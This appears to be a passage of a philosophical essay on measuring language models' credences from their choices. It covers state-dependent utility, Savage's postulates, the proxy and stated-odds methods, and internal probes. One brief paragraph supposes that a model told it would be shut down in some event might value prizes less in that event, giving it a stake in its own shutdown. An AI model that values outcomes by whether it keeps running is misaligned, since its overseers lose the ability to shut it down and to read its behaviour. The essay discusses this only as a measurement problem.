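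Suppose an agent seems to have a credence of 0.3 in rain and 0.7 in dry weather, and a bicycle has a utility of 100. A bet that gives the agent the bicycle if it rains, and otherwise an outcome with utility 0, has an expected utility of 0.3 × 100 = 30. We could equally say that the agent's credence in rain is 0.5 and that the bicycle has a utility of 60 in rain and 140 in dry weather. The bet's expected utility is still 0.5 × 60 = 30. The opposite bet, which gives the agent the bicycle only in dry weather, has an expected utility of 70 on either description, since 0.7 × 100 = 0.5 × 140.

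We could do this for every agent that satisfies the postulates so, as Baccelli points out, we could describe them all as having the same credences. One language model might accept nearly any bet on rain while another turned down all but the most generous, and we could describe both as 50% confident that it will rain. Bolker's theorem also allows different credences to fit the same preferences, but there we can adjust only a single number. In Savage's theory, we can adjust the credence in every state separately, as long as the credences stay positive and add up to 1.

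Choices determine the agent's utilities much better than its credences. The new description multiplies all the utilities in a given state by the same number, so if headphones were halfway in value between a bicycle and a pencil, they still are, in both rain and dry weather. Baccelli concludes that choices largely identify what the agent desires within each state, though not what it believes.

Some of the alternative descriptions are absurd. If we say this agent is 99% confident of rain, we must also say that a bicycle is worth 231 times as much to it in dry weather as in rain. We can reasonably reject that description, but our reason comes from what we know about bicycles and the people or machines that want them, not from the agent's preferences between bets. Smaller differences, such as a prize being worth twice as much in one state as in another, are ordinary.

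All the descriptions predict the same bets, so the problem doesn't matter to someone who only wants to predict how the agent will bet. It does matter to the doctor who asks a model about kidney disease and needs to know the model's credence.

### Why the postulates allow it

P3 keeps the ranking of outcomes from varying with the state, and P4 keeps the ranking of events from varying with the prize. Together they rule out some forms of state-dependent utility but not all, as Baccelli (2015) shows in *Do bets reveal beliefs?* using a story from letters between Savage and Robert Aumann.

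Mr. Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. We want to know how likely he thinks she is to survive, so we offer him bets of up to $100. If she lives, x dollars have a utility of x. If she dies, the value he places on money could change in several ways:

| If she dies, Mr. Smith is | Utility of x dollars if she dies | His real credence that she will die | What his bets suggest |
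|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | √x | 1/2 | No consistent order of likelihood, which violates P4 |
| Ascetic | −x | 1/3 | Her death is less likely than an impossible event, and his preferences violate P3 |
| Devastated | The same for every x | 1/2 | A credence of 0, with no violation |
| Downhearted | x/2 | 1/2 | A credence of 1/3, with no violation |

The cautious husband's bets conflict because his preference between them changes with the size of the prize. One bet pays if she dies. The other pays if she survives and a particular one of five lottery tickets wins, a combination he considers 10% likely. With a prize of $100, the bet on her death is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 and the other is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10, so he prefers the other. With a prize of $9, they are worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and 0.1 × 9 = 0.9, so he prefers the bet on her death, and an experimenter who tried both prizes would notice the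 switch.

No such test identifies the downhearted husband. For any prize of x dollars, a bet on his wife's survival is worth 0.5x to him and a bet on her death is worth 0.25x. He behaves exactly like a man who is two-thirds confident that she will live and who would value the money equally either way.

If the other postulates hold, P3 and P4 together require the utilities in different states to differ only in their zero and unit, except in states where the agent is indifferent between all outcomes. Multiplying the utilities in each state s by p(s)/q(s) changes only their unit, so it cannot violate P3 or P4. A stricter postulate would not help either, because a postulate about preferences between acts can only allow or rule out a set of preferences, and both descriptions share the same set.

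The example of the devastated husband raises another difficulty. Savage's theorem assigns a probability of zero to any event in which the payoffs make no difference to the agent's preferences, but an agent may also ignore those payoffs because nothing it could win in that event would matter to it. Baccelli gives the example of a political expert who is sure that a certain candidate will win an election, but thinks his victory would be such a disaster that she doesn't care how much money she would have afterward. She won't give up anything for a bet on him, so an observer would conclude that she thinks he cannot win.

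If we asked a language model to bet on human extinction and its choices never depended on what the bets paid after extinction, we couldn't tell from those choices whether it considered extinction impossible or saw no use for a prize once everyone was dead. We can establish only two things about an event's probability from preferences between acts: that it is above 0, if the preferences depend on what happens when the event occurs, and that it is below 1, if they also depend on what happens when it doesn't.

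### Why Ramsey's neutral proposition does not help

Ramsey's method infers a credence of 1/2 in a neutral proposition N when the agent doesn't mind which of the bicycle and the pencil depends on N. But, as with the lemonade, the same indifference fits another credence if the prizes are worth more when N is true. If every prize is worth twice as much, it fits a credence of 1/3, because

(1/3) · 2u(bicycle) + (2/3) · u(pencil) = (1/3) · 2u(pencil) + (2/3) · u(bicycle).

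Baccelli (2019) notes in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* that some of Ramsey's successors define a neutral proposition by this indifference between gambles. On their definition, N can be neutral even if the agent's credence in it is 1/3. Ramsey's own definition requires that the agent not care whether N is true, which is meant to exclude the second description. But choices between gambles on N don't reveal whether the agent cares, because the agent never chooses whether N is true. Baccelli objects that Ramsey's requirement assumes the problem is solved instead of solving it.

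### Dollars and yen

In 1990 the statisticians Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane and the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld gave an example in which two observers apply Savage's method to the same agent and get different credences. The three states differ in the exchange rate between dollars and yen:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yen per dollar | 100 | 125 | 150 |
| Dollar value of 300 yen | $3.00 | $2.40 | $2.00 |
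| Credence inferred from dollar bets | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Credence inferred from yen bets | 0.405 | 0.324 | 0.270 |

The agent is indifferent between three bets, each of which pays one dollar in a different state. An observer who assumes that the agent values a dollar equally in every state will infer that the agent considers the three states equally likely.

The other observer offers prizes in yen. The agent would rather win 300 yen in state 1, where they are worth $3, than in state 3, where they are worth $2. If the observer assumes that a yen is worth the same in every state, this preference looks like a belief that state 1 is more likely than state 3. The agent values the three bets in the ratio 3 to 2.4 to 2. Dividing each number by their total of 7.4 gives the credences in the last row of the table.

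Each observer's analysis satisfies Savage's postulates and yields a unique probability function, but the observers disagree about which acts are constant. An act that pays one dollar in every state pays 100, 125 or 150 yen depending on the state, so it is constant for the observer who measures outcomes in dollars but not for the one who measures them in yen. Savage's theory takes as given which outcomes count as the same, and the agent's preferences can't settle that.

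Dollars may seem the obvious choice only because the example began with them. If the agent lived in Tokyo and bought everything at fixed prices in yen, it would be more natural to trust the yen bets. If it lived somewhere else and cared about neither currency for its own sake, both sets of credences could be wrong.

### Small worlds

Savage had found a version of this difficulty in his own theory. As the omelet example showed, anyone applying the theory must describe a small world that leaves most things out. A prize in a small world is an opportunity in a larger one. If you win a car, for example, you get whatever you can do with a car, which may depend on facts the description omitted.

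Savage asked when the preferences in a small world would lead to the right probabilities. Suppose the agent satisfies the postulates in both worlds, and P is its probability function in the larger one. The probability that the small world assigns to an event B is then

Q(B) = P(B) × (what the prize adds if B happens ÷ what the prize adds on average).

For the yen bets, a prize of 300 yen adds $3 in state 1 and about $2.47 on average. So Q(state 1) is 1/3 × 3/2.47, or 0.405, as in the table. Q and P agree only if the prize adds the same amount in every event. The postulates can hold in the small world even when this condition fails, and Savage couldn't find a practical way to check it without describing the larger world.

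Savage thought the danger of being misled was remote, and gave lotteries as a safe case, since the number drawn normally has no effect on what you could do with a car. This supports using lottery tickets to measure credences, because a prize should be worth the same whichever ticket wins. But the measurement compares a lottery ticket with a bet on some other event, and events such as elections, epidemics and wars do change what people can do with their prizes.

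Savage handled the case of Mr. Smith as he did the picnic, by describing the outcomes more fully, for example as "$50 and the operation has failed". Baccelli objects that Savage's method would then require preferences about impossible acts, such as one that yields "$50 and the operation has succeeded" even if Mrs. Smith dies.

Binmore (2017) complains in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* that modern Bayesians ignore Savage's restriction to small worlds. Judging by Savage's formula, keeping the world small seems to have a drawback too, because the facts we leave out may make a prize more valuable in some states than in others.

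### An epidemic bet

The following example is invented, but an experimenter could easily run it. Suppose we offer a language model a choice between these options, with any money to be paid at the end of next year:

- a hospital receives $1,000 if there is an epidemic next year
- the hospital receives $1,000 if one of 30 tickets wins a 100-ticket lottery that has nothing to do with epidemics

The model is indifferent. It is tempting to conclude that its credence in an epidemic is 0.30.

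Let p be the model's credence. Suppose the donation adds 1 unit of utility if there is no epidemic and k units if there is. The bet on an epidemic is worth pk. The lottery may pay out whether or not there is an epidemic, so it is worth 0.3 × (pk + 1 − p). Setting the two equal and solving for p gives

p = 0.3 / (k − 0.3(k − 1)).

| Value of the donation in an epidemic, compared with its value otherwise (k) | Credence in an epidemic |
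|---|---|
| One-tenth as much | 0.81 |
| Half as much | 0.46 |
| The same | 0.30 |
| Twice as much | 0.18 |
| Ten times as much | 0.04 |

The model's choice depends only on the difference the donation makes, not on how bad the model thinks an epidemic would be. The choice doesn't affect whether the epidemic happens, so the epidemic's badness adds the same amount to the value of both options.

The formula divides the apparent odds of 3 to 7 by k. With two states, this leaves the same freedom as Smolin and Wilder's formula.

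A lottery with more tickets would measure the apparent credence more precisely, but it would not help us determine k. Trying several prizes helps only if k differs between them. Suppose the model's credence really is 0.30, and a donation to a hospital is worth twice as much in an epidemic, while a donation to a theater is worth half as much. The model would be indifferent between a bet on an epidemic and about 46 tickets when the hospital gets the money, but only about 18 when the theater does. This violates P4, so the experimenter would know that something was wrong.

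If both donations were worth twice as much in an epidemic, the model would switch at 46 tickets each time. This agreement shows only that k is the same for both prizes. Since k could still be any positive number, the experimenter can't conclude that the model's credence is 0.46.

### Where state-dependent utility might come from

State-dependent utility most likely arises in a language model as it does in people, because a prize is more useful in some circumstances than in others. A model that prefers to help patients has a reason to value a donation of masks more in an epidemic. This requires some understanding of what masks are for, but not unusual or incoherent values.

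The problem can also arise when an agent's choices have real consequences. Suppose the coding agent from earlier, which can inspect only one of two files before making a repair, has one file that handles payments and another that sets the color of a button. It considers a payment bug three times as important to fix. If p is its credence that the bug is in the payments file, it will open that file first when 3p is greater than 1 − p, which means when p is above 1/4. An observer who assumed that the fix was worth the same in either file would wrongly infer that p is above 1/2.

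Experimenters could try to avoid this by offering prizes with no particular use, such as points, since there is no obvious reason for a point to be worth more in an epidemic. But a model has no obvious reason to want points, other than being prompted to. The prizes a model is most likely to care about, such as healthy patients and working code, are also the ones whose value is most likely to depend on the state.

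Some events might change the value of nearly every prize. If a model were told that its developer would shut it down in a certain event, it might place less value on any task or resource it would receive in that event. Its bets would then understate its credence in being shut down, and varying the prizes wouldn't reveal the error if they all lost value in the same proportion.

### Disliking the bet itself

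Training models to avoid causing harm may also make them reluctant to profit from it. A model might turn down a bet on an epidemic because it finds such bets distasteful. This resembles state-dependent utility but is a different problem. With state-dependent utility, the prize is worth less to the model in an epidemic even if it comes as a gift, whereas a model that dislikes the bet may value the prize just as much in an epidemic and object only to winning it that way.

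Suppose a prize has a utility of 1 whether or not there is an epidemic, but picking the bet on an epidemic lowers the model's utility by 0.1. If its credence in an epidemic is 0.4, the bet has an expected utility of 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, and the model is indifferent between the bet and 30 tickets. It makes the same choice as in the earlier example, although k is 1 here.

An experimenter can distinguish state-dependent utility from an aversion to betting on an epidemic by also offering a bet against one. If the only complication is state-dependent utility, a model that ranks the bet on an epidemic equal to 30 tickets must rank the bet against it equal to 70, whatever the value of k. If the model instead has the aversion, but none to betting against an epidemic, the second bet is worth 0.6, or 60 tickets, and the two numbers of tickets add up to 90 instead of 100.

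A total below 100 could also come from a preference for known chances, as in Ellsberg's example. Changing the size of the prize may help distinguish the two explanations. If the dislike of betting on an epidemic lowers utility by a fixed amount, it matters less when the prize is larger. With a prize worth ten times as much, the model would be indifferent between the bet on an epidemic and 39 tickets, close to its real credence of 0.4. With maxmin preferences, the number of tickets wouldn't change. But if the dislike grew with the prize, the size of the prize might make no difference, and the experimenter would have to compare the model's bets on epidemics with its bets on harmless events.

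Baccelli distinguishes utilities that depend on the option chosen from utilities that depend on the state, and shows that dependence on the option can also be impossible to detect. This happens if the agent's credences depend on the option too, in a way that exactly cancels the effect on its utilities. A model choosing between bets on next year's epidemics has little reason to think its choice will affect them, so the comparison with the opposite bet should usually work.

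The weaker models that Smolin and Wilder tested often had higher thresholds for bets than for equivalent decisions about costs. A dislike of betting would explain this, but in the medical task, so would points being worth less to the model when the patient is sick. A model gained points from a bet only if the patient had the disease, so the bets can't distinguish these explanations. The task about social-science experiments would be a better test, since it's hard to see why a point should be worth less when one version of an experiment produces a higher average than the other.

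### Too few choices

Credences and utilities can be hard to separate even if we know the utilities don't vary with the state. An option with an expected utility of 0.3 might offer a 30% chance of the best outcome, or a 60% chance of an outcome half as good. Helzner's *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* measures how much trouble this causes with realistic amounts of data.

Helzner set the credences and utilities of simulated agents, generated their choices and tried to recover both from the choices alone. Each agent chose by a formula like the one for a model's choice between two letters, with expected utilities in place of scores and a number that set how sensitive the agent's choices were to them. The method recovered this sensitivity fairly well but recovered the credences and utilities poorly, because an error in the credences could make up for an error in the utilities.

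Choices between lotteries with stated chances ought to help determine an agent's utilities, since the agent's own credences play no part in them. Helzner proved that enough choices between sufficiently varied lotteries would determine the utilities exactly. But replacing 25 of a set of 50 choices with lottery choices shrank the range of uncertainty about the utilities by only about 0.8%. These lotteries were not designed to be as informative as possible, and better ones might shrink it further.

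A more basic limitation of the experiments with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was that they used too few options to determine the models' credences. Each model made about 300 choices at each temperature, but always among the same 30 insurance claims or the same 30 gambles. Helzner described a model's credences with 64 adjustable numbers for the claims and 96 for the gambles, while 30 options provide at most 29 independent differences in expected utility. More choices among the same options would not have helped. The experiments needed more options or a simpler description of the credences.

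The simulated agents' credences had only 10 adjustable numbers, so collecting more choices should eventually determine them. But if utility is state-dependent, neither more choices nor more options would determine an agent's credences, because any possible act's expected utility is the same under each competing pair of credences and utilities.

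## Ways to recover a unique credence

In the epidemic example, a model's indifference between the bet and 30 lottery tickets implied a credence of 0.30 if the hospital's donation was worth the same in an epidemic as otherwise, and 0.18 if it was worth twice as much. Finding the model's credence therefore also requires finding k, the ratio of the donation's value in an epidemic to its value otherwise. Some proposals find k through an extra assumption or further choices, keeping the original aim of deriving credences from preferences. Others give up that aim and rely on what an agent says or, for a language model, on the numbers inside the network.

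### Assuming that values stay the same

The usual remedy is to assume that k is 1. The economist Edi Karni, whom Baccelli quotes, calls this a convention, because the axioms don't imply it and no choice can test it. Savage admitted in a letter to Aumann that the problem was serious, but added, "I am willing to live with it until something better comes along".

In *Belief identification by proxy*, Tsakas (2023) explains why people mistake the convention for a consequence of the axioms. If a model satisfies P3, P4 and the other axioms, its choices fit a description in which k is 1, and people easily forget that the same choices fit other descriptions equally well.

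For purposes other than predicting bets, Tsakas thinks the convention is reasonable only if we are confident that the agent has no stake in which state occurs. It is hard to be confident of that when the states concern an epidemic, a patient's illness or the model's own shutdown.

### Betting on a proxy

Tsakas's own remedy is to make the assumption about a different event, called a proxy. The proxy must be correlated with the event we care about, and its overall chance must be known. The agent must also have no stake in the proxy once it knows whether the event we care about has happened.

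Tsakas's example is a woman whose husband is paralyzed but may recover. She would enjoy money more if he recovered. Her attitude to an insurance policy suggests that she is 90% confident of his recovery, but only if a dollar is worth the same to her either way. Suppose he joins a drug trial in which half the patients get a placebo. She cares whether he recovers, but whether or not he does, she doesn't care which treatment he had.

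We can therefore offer her bets on his treatment that count only if he recovers, and others that count only if he doesn't. Suppose they show that she would be 80% confident he had the drug if he recovered, and 40% confident if he didn't. The overall chance of getting the drug is 50%, so her credence r that he will recover must satisfy

0.8r + 0.4(1 − r) = 0.5,

which makes r 0.25. Her credence that he will get the placebo and recover is 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05, so her credence in recovery given the placebo is 0.05/0.5, or 0.10. Since a placebo changes nothing, this is also her credence without the trial. The insurance suggested 0.90 because a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers.

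The same method could work for the epidemic. Suppose half of all winters bring a harmless wind pattern that is more common in epidemic years. We offer the model a choice between two options that pay the same donation. One pays if there is an epidemic and the wind pattern occurs, and the other pays if there is an epidemic and one of a certain set of lottery tickets wins. Both options pay only in an epidemic, so k multiplies the value of each and cancels out. Suppose the model is indifferent when the set contains 850 of the 1,000 tickets, and at 425 tickets when both options instead pay only if there is no epidemic. Its credence in an epidemic is then (0.5 − 0.425)/(0.85 − 0.425), or about 0.18, which implies that k is 2.

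The result is sensitive to small errors. If the model had switched at 450 tickets instead of 425, its calculated credence would have been 0.125, and at 400 it would have been 0.22. A change of wording could easily shift the switching point by 25 tickets, so the experimenter would have to average over many versions of each question.

The experimenter also can't invent the correlation. A prompt that gave the wind pattern's chance as 85% in epidemic years, 42.5% in other years and 50% overall would imply that the chance of an epidemic is about 18%. The model has to supply the two conditional chances from its own beliefs.

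Tsakas accepts that choices can sometimes refute the assumptions about a proxy but can never confirm them. The proxy approach has the advantage that researchers can look for a proxy that makes the assumptions plausible. Tsakas also describes a method by the economist Jay Lu, in which the experimenter gives an agent different kinds of information and records how often it then chooses each option. The main drawback of Lu's method is that it may need a lot of data, which is less of a problem with language models.

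### Telling the model the odds

Another way to find k is to ask what the agent would prefer if it knew the chances. Karni and Schmeidler (1980), in *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, imagine a football fan deciding whether to watch a game in an open stadium or on television. If the forecast gives a 15% chance of rain, going to the stadium means a 15% chance of watching in the rain and an 85% chance of watching in good weather. Before hearing any forecast, the fan can compare this gamble with staying at home, and might plan to go only if the chance of rain is below 10%.

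Karni and Schmeidler assume that the agent can rank all such lotteries, including ones that give rain different chances. Because the lotteries state the chances, the ranking shows how much each prize is worth in each state. A consistency axiom then connects this ranking to the agent's ordinary preferences. If two options differ only in what they give in one state, the agent has to rank them the same way whether it is using the stated chances or its own credences. (The axiom makes an exception for states the agent considers impossible.)

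Suppose each ticket gives a 1% chance of the $1,000 donation. Epidemic tickets count only if there is an epidemic, and other tickets count only if there isn't. We tell the model that a fair coin will decide whether there is an epidemic, and it is indifferent between 45 epidemic tickets and 90 of the others. Since the two states are equally likely, the donation is worth twice as much to the model in an epidemic as it is otherwise. So k is 2, and the model's credence is about 0.18.

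Karni and Schmeidler prove that the credences are unique if, in every state, the agent prefers some prizes to others. Their later note, *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016), gives the more general result that the credences are unique once we set aside the states in which all prizes are equally desirable. The method can't determine the agent's credences in those states. For example, if a model placed no value on any prize after human extinction, its credence in extinction could be anything below 1.

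In 1983 Karni, Schmeidler and Karl Vind published a version that requires fewer preferences. Wakker (1987), in *Subjective Probabilities for State Dependent Continuous Utility*, describes and extends it to prizes such as sums of money. The experimenter chooses one probability for each state and asks only for the agent's preferences under those probabilities, so the football fan no longer has to compare watching in the stadium when it is certain to rain with watching at home when it is certain to be dry.

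The disadvantage is that the choice of probabilities is arbitrary. Karni and Mongin (2000), in *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices*, point out that the 1983 method therefore does not guarantee a unique credence. Two experimenters could get these results from the same model:

| Stated chance of an epidemic | Other tickets that are as good as 45 epidemic tickets | k | Inferred credence |
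|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90 | 2 | 0.18 |
| 10% | 20 | 4 | 0.10 |

Each experimenter can apply the 1983 theorem and get a single answer, because the theorem doesn't connect the model's preferences under one set of odds to its preferences under another. In the 1980 theory, one ranking covers all the odds, and the independence axiom gives each prize a single utility in each state. A model with k = 2 would then have to be indifferent between 45 epidemic tickets and 10 of the others when the stated chance is 10%.

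Karni and Mongin add that the 1980 method can disagree with Anscombe and Aumann's even when an agent's preferences look state-independent. In the epidemic example, Anscombe and Aumann's method would give 0.30 instead of 0.18. Karni and Mongin argue that the 1980 method gives the agent's real beliefs.

But this depends on another assumption that choices can't confirm. When a prompt states the odds, the model might value the donation twice as much in an epidemic as it would otherwise, and when the prompt doesn't, it might value the donation equally in both states. Its credence would then be 0.30 after all. The consistency axiom would not reveal the difference, because doubling every utility in an epidemic doesn't change the order of options that differ only in an epidemic. Karni and Schmeidler have in effect replaced the assumption that values don't vary with the state by the assumption that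 they don't vary with what the agent knows about the odds. This is more plausible for a football fan than for a language model, which may respond to a prompt that contains a probability in ways that have little to do with belief.

There is some evidence that giving a model new information can change its utilities as well as its beliefs. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin and colleagues added an accurate probability of disease to the prompts for their medical tasks. If this had changed only the models' beliefs, the researchers should have been able to predict how much the decisions would improve by replacing the old probabilities and keeping the utilities they had inferred for missed diseases, false alarms and deferrals. The predicted and actual improvements had a correlation of −0.26. The correlation rose to 0.75 when the researchers let the utilities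 change too.

The second prediction was easier, because the researchers inferred the new costs from the same decisions whose results they were predicting. They again emphasize the drop in deferrals, whereas Karni and Schmeidler's method depends on how a prize's value compares between states. The original costs may also have been wrong, because they depended on the models' stated probabilities. Adding random errors to those probabilities made little difference, but a model that consistently overstated its credences could seem to change its values when it had only received better information. The experiment therefore gives reason to be cautious about the assumption but does not refute it.

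An experimenter could partly test whether k is constant by stating several different odds. If k is 2, then 45 epidemic tickets should be as good as 90 of the others when the chance of an epidemic is 50%, and 5 should be as good as 90 when the chance is 90%. If k varied with the odds, the 1980 theory would not apply. A constant k would make it more plausible, but would not prove, that k is the same when the prompt states no odds.

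### Letting the agent influence the outcome

The economist Jacques Drèze proposed in 1961 that an agent's credences become measurable if the agent can affect which state occurs. Suppose a coding agent has a 0.6 chance of finishing a repair by tonight if it concentrates on the repair and a 0.3 chance if it works on something else, and it doesn't mind which it does. If we offer it a prize for finishing, it will concentrate on the repair, and the bet will be worth as much to it as 60 of the 100 tickets in a lottery for the same prize. If we offer the prize for not finishing, it will work on something else, and the bet will be worth 70 tickets.

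To see why this helps, try to redescribe the agent with different credences. We multiply its credences in "finished" by a and its credences in "unfinished" by b, and adjust the utilities to compensate. The new credences have to add up to 1 both when the agent concentrates and when it doesn't:

0.6a + 0.4b = 1

0.3a + 0.7b = 1.

The only solution is a = b = 1, which leaves the credences unchanged. If the agent had no influence and its credence were 0.3, only the second equation would apply, and many pairs would satisfy it.

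Baccelli generalizes this result. With n states, the agent must use at least n probability functions, none of which is a weighted combination of the others. The proof assumes that exerting influence doesn't reduce the agent's utility, or reduces it by the same amount however the agent does so. It also assumes that a prize's utility may depend on the state but not on which option the agent chose. If each option could have its own set of state-dependent utilities, the original problem would arise again for every option.

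Drèze concluded, paradoxically, that we can define an event's probability precisely "only when that probability is chosen by the decision-maker". This would rule out most of the credences people want from a language model. Tsakas notes that the method can't be used for facts that are already settled, such as whether a patient has kidney disease. It may also work poorly for coding agents, because an agent that strongly prefers that the repair be finished will concentrate on it whichever bet we offer, so we will observe only one pair of chances.

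### Agents without a single credence

Baccelli argues that influence is sufficient under these assumptions but not necessary. The two equations require only that the agent use different probabilities to evaluate different options, and an agent may do that without being able to affect anything, as in the maxmin model.

Suppose a model's set of probabilities for an epidemic runs from 0.2 to 0.4, and it judges each option by its lowest expected utility. It uses 0.2 to evaluate a bet on an epidemic, which is then worth 20 tickets, and 0.4 to evaluate a bet against one, which is worth 60. To redescribe it, we would have to satisfy

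0.2a + 0.8b = 1

0.4a + 0.6b = 1,

and again the only solution is a = b = 1. No description with a different k fits, so the model's choices determine the range from 0.2 to 0.4, though not a single credence within it.

An observer can work out k because the model's credence in an epidemic changes at the point where it is equally well off in both states. The model uses 0.2 if its tickets would leave it better off in an epidemic and 0.4 if they would leave it worse off. If k is 1, the credence changes when the model holds equal numbers of epidemic tickets and other tickets. If k were 2, it would change when the model held twice as many of the others. An agent with a single credence has no such change for an observer to detect.

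Baccelli's result shows that state-dependent utility can be less of a problem for theories that weaken Savage's axioms than for Savage's own theory, although economists had generally thought it was just as much of one. Choices never identify the beliefs of an agent that obeys Savage's axioms, but if a model violates the sure-thing principle, as Qwen3-4B seems to, its choices may reveal more about how it values its prizes.

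The result needs the same assumptions as before. Utilities can't depend on the option chosen, and we must be able to describe the set of probabilities with a finite list. All of the probabilities must be positive, and enough of them must be independent. Baccelli also warns that the set may not measure belief alone. A wide range could mean that the model is very unsure how likely an epidemic is, or that it strongly dislikes being unsure.

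The method also fails to determine k if the model thinks an epidemic would be so bad that no donation could make up for it. The model is then worse off in an epidemic whatever tickets it holds, so it always uses 0.4, and its choices between bets look exactly like those of an agent with a single credence. The method is therefore most likely to work for events the agent hardly cares about, where it was already fairly safe to assume that k was 1.

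### A test that allows values to vary

Echenique and Saito have a version of their test that allows utility to depend on the state, which Andrews suggests for agents that expect to need money more in some states than in others. Suppose a model buys claims that pay a dollar if it rains or a dollar if it stays dry:

| | Budget | Price of a rain claim | Price of a dry claim | The model buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
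| Round 1 | $10 | $0.40 | $0.60 | 13 rain claims and 8 dry claims |
| Round 2 | $20 | $0.20 | $0.80 | 16 rain claims and 21 dry claims |

If money is worth the same in any weather, these purchases conflict, because the first requires a credence in rain of at least 0.4 and the second requires one of at most 0.2. But a model whose marginal utility of money diminishes faster in the rain could sensibly make both purchases, so they pass the state-dependent test.

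They then fit every credence in rain above 0 and below 1, because rescaling the utilities can offset any change in the credence. We can therefore use the state-dependent test to check whether some credences and utilities fit, but not to narrow down the credences. The model would have failed the test if it had bought 6 rain claims and 11 dry claims in round 2 with a budget of $10. It would then have bought fewer rain claims and more dry claims when rain claims became relatively cheaper, which no credence could explain, even with a different concave utility function for each state.

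### Asking the model

The decision theorist Robert Nau, whom Baccelli quotes, concluded that true probabilities have to be "revealed by unsubstantiated verbal reports". If the model's stated probability of an epidemic is 18%, and we accept that report, its indifference at 30 tickets implies that k is 2. If the stated probability is 30%, k is 1. Smolin and Wilder fix the scale of their hidden number this way, and Joyce takes a similar approach in proposing to add judgments about which propositions are more likely.

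This gives up on deriving credences from choices. The credence comes from the report, and the choices are evidence only about values. Baccelli also counts Karni and Schmeidler's later work as relying on verbal reports, presumably because nobody can set the chance of an epidemic to 50% and then watch what a person does. The distinction between choices and reports is less clear for a language model, since its hypothetical choices are also answers to questions.

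A model's reported probabilities and its choices between bets can be wrong in different ways, and checking one against the other doesn't determine the scale of its credences. A model that always stated odds three times as high as its real ones could still pass both of Yamin and colleagues' tests in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*.

We could ask the model about its values instead of its credences, since either would be enough to find the other, but the evidence is discouraging. Yamin and colleagues asked models in the four medical tasks how they weighed the different errors. The weightings that GPT-5 with minimal reasoning reported predicted only 24% of its decisions, worse than guessing among the three options. Weightings inferred from its decisions predicted 82%, though the researchers had fitted them to those same decisions. The gap was much smaller for Llama, at 55% and 61%.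 Asking about a specific patient instead of the task in general didn't reliably help.

Every model's stated concern about missed diseases, relative to false alarms, was greater than its decisions implied. But the researchers had to trust the models' stated probabilities to reach that conclusion. The decisions can't show whether a model overstated its concern or reported its concern accurately but stated probabilities higher than its actual credences.

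### Looking inside the network

Herrmann and Levinstein propose looking for beliefs in the model's internal computations. Researchers can record every number a network computes as it processes a sentence, change some of those numbers and see how the output changes. They often use a probe, a separate program that estimates from some of these numbers whether the model represents the sentence as true.

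A probe can easily track a property other than truth. Herrmann and Levinstein examined an earlier probe that identified true and false sentences with over 80% accuracy on a set of common facts. When they added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even after they gave it some training on other negations. In an ordinary set of facts, truth coincides with many other properties, such as being easy to verify online or being what most Westerners believe.

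They therefore suggest four standards for calling an internal representation a belief:

- Accuracy: it is mostly right about subjects on which we expect the model to have true beliefs.
- Coherence: it roughly obeys the laws of logic or probability and doesn't change when we reword a sentence.
- Uniformity: researchers can read it in the same way across different subjects.
- Use: it guides what the model outputs.

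A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree. None of the standards involves utilities, so a representation that met all four could in principle give us a credence in an epidemic even if we didn't know k.

Choosing the scale remains difficult. A probe trained on sentences labeled true or false may output 0.18 because 18% of the sentences with similar internal patterns were true. That number describes the evidence the network's state gives an outside observer, which need not match the model's own confidence. Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy standard favors the scale on which the model's credences would be most accurate. They compare it to the principle of charity, under which an interpreter assumes that a speaker's beliefs are mostly true. This is a reasonable way to choose between descriptions that fit equally well, but it makes an overconfident model harder to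 recognize.

Researchers can also confuse beliefs with values when they change the representation to see what it does. Suppose they strengthen a pattern in the network and the model becomes more willing to bet on an epidemic. The pattern may represent how likely an epidemic is, or how much a hospital needs money during one. Repeating the change with the odds stated in the prompt could help to distinguish these. If the pattern represents value, strengthening it should still make the model favor bets on an epidemic when the prompt gives the chance of one as 50%. If it represents only the model's credence, and the model accepts the stated odds, strengthening it should not affect the bets.

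## Whether having credences requires preferences that fit the axioms

Premise 1 of the sceptical argument is that a model has determinate credences only if its preferences satisfy the axioms of a representation theorem and thereby fix what those credences are. Representation theorems show that if an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, an observer can describe the agent as maximizing expected utility. They don't prove Premise 1, because it adds a claim about what credences are.

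Suppose a model prefers a bet on rain to 32 lottery tickets out of 100, but prefers 33 tickets to the bet. What this tells us depends on how preferences and credences are related:

| Claim | What the switch shows | If the model's other preferences break the axioms |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences constitute credences | Being about 33% confident of rain consists in having this preference and others that fit it. | The model has no determinate credence in rain. |
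| Preferences are evidence of credences | The model is probably about 33% confident of rain, and this helped cause the switch. | The evidence is weaker, but the model may still have a credence. |
| Preferences only allow a description | An observer can predict the model's bets by calculating with 0.33. | The predictions get worse, and nothing follows about what the model believes. |

Premise 1 depends on the claim that preferences constitute credences. If preferences were only evidence of credences, a model whose preferences violate the axioms could still have credences, just as a room with a broken thermometer still has a temperature.

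Ramsey's view is open to dispute. Bradley (2004), in *Ramsey's representation theorem*, argues that we must understand the theorem as a solution to the problem of measuring partial belief. That suggests preferences are evidence of credences, since most things we measure exist before we measure them. But Ramsey also described the degree of a belief as, roughly, how far we are prepared to act on it, which is closer to the claim that preferences constitute credences.

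### Behaviorists and mentalists

Keeling and Street distinguish two readings of decision theory. Behaviorists, whose view is common in economics, treat credences and utilities as formal constructs that we derive from an agent's choices. Mentalists treat them as real mental states that explain those choices. A mentalist can say that the walker took the umbrella because they were confident of rain and hated getting wet. A behaviorist who says the same thing is only summarizing how this choice fits with the walker's other choices.

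Premise 1 is true almost by definition for a behaviorist. But then the conclusion that models have no determinate credences means little more than that their choices don't fit the axioms, and a model might still have what we ordinarily call confidence. Meacham and Weisberg make a similar complaint about defining "degree of belief" as whatever number the theorem supplies. Anyone can define the term that way, but they then have to show that the number has something to do with belief.

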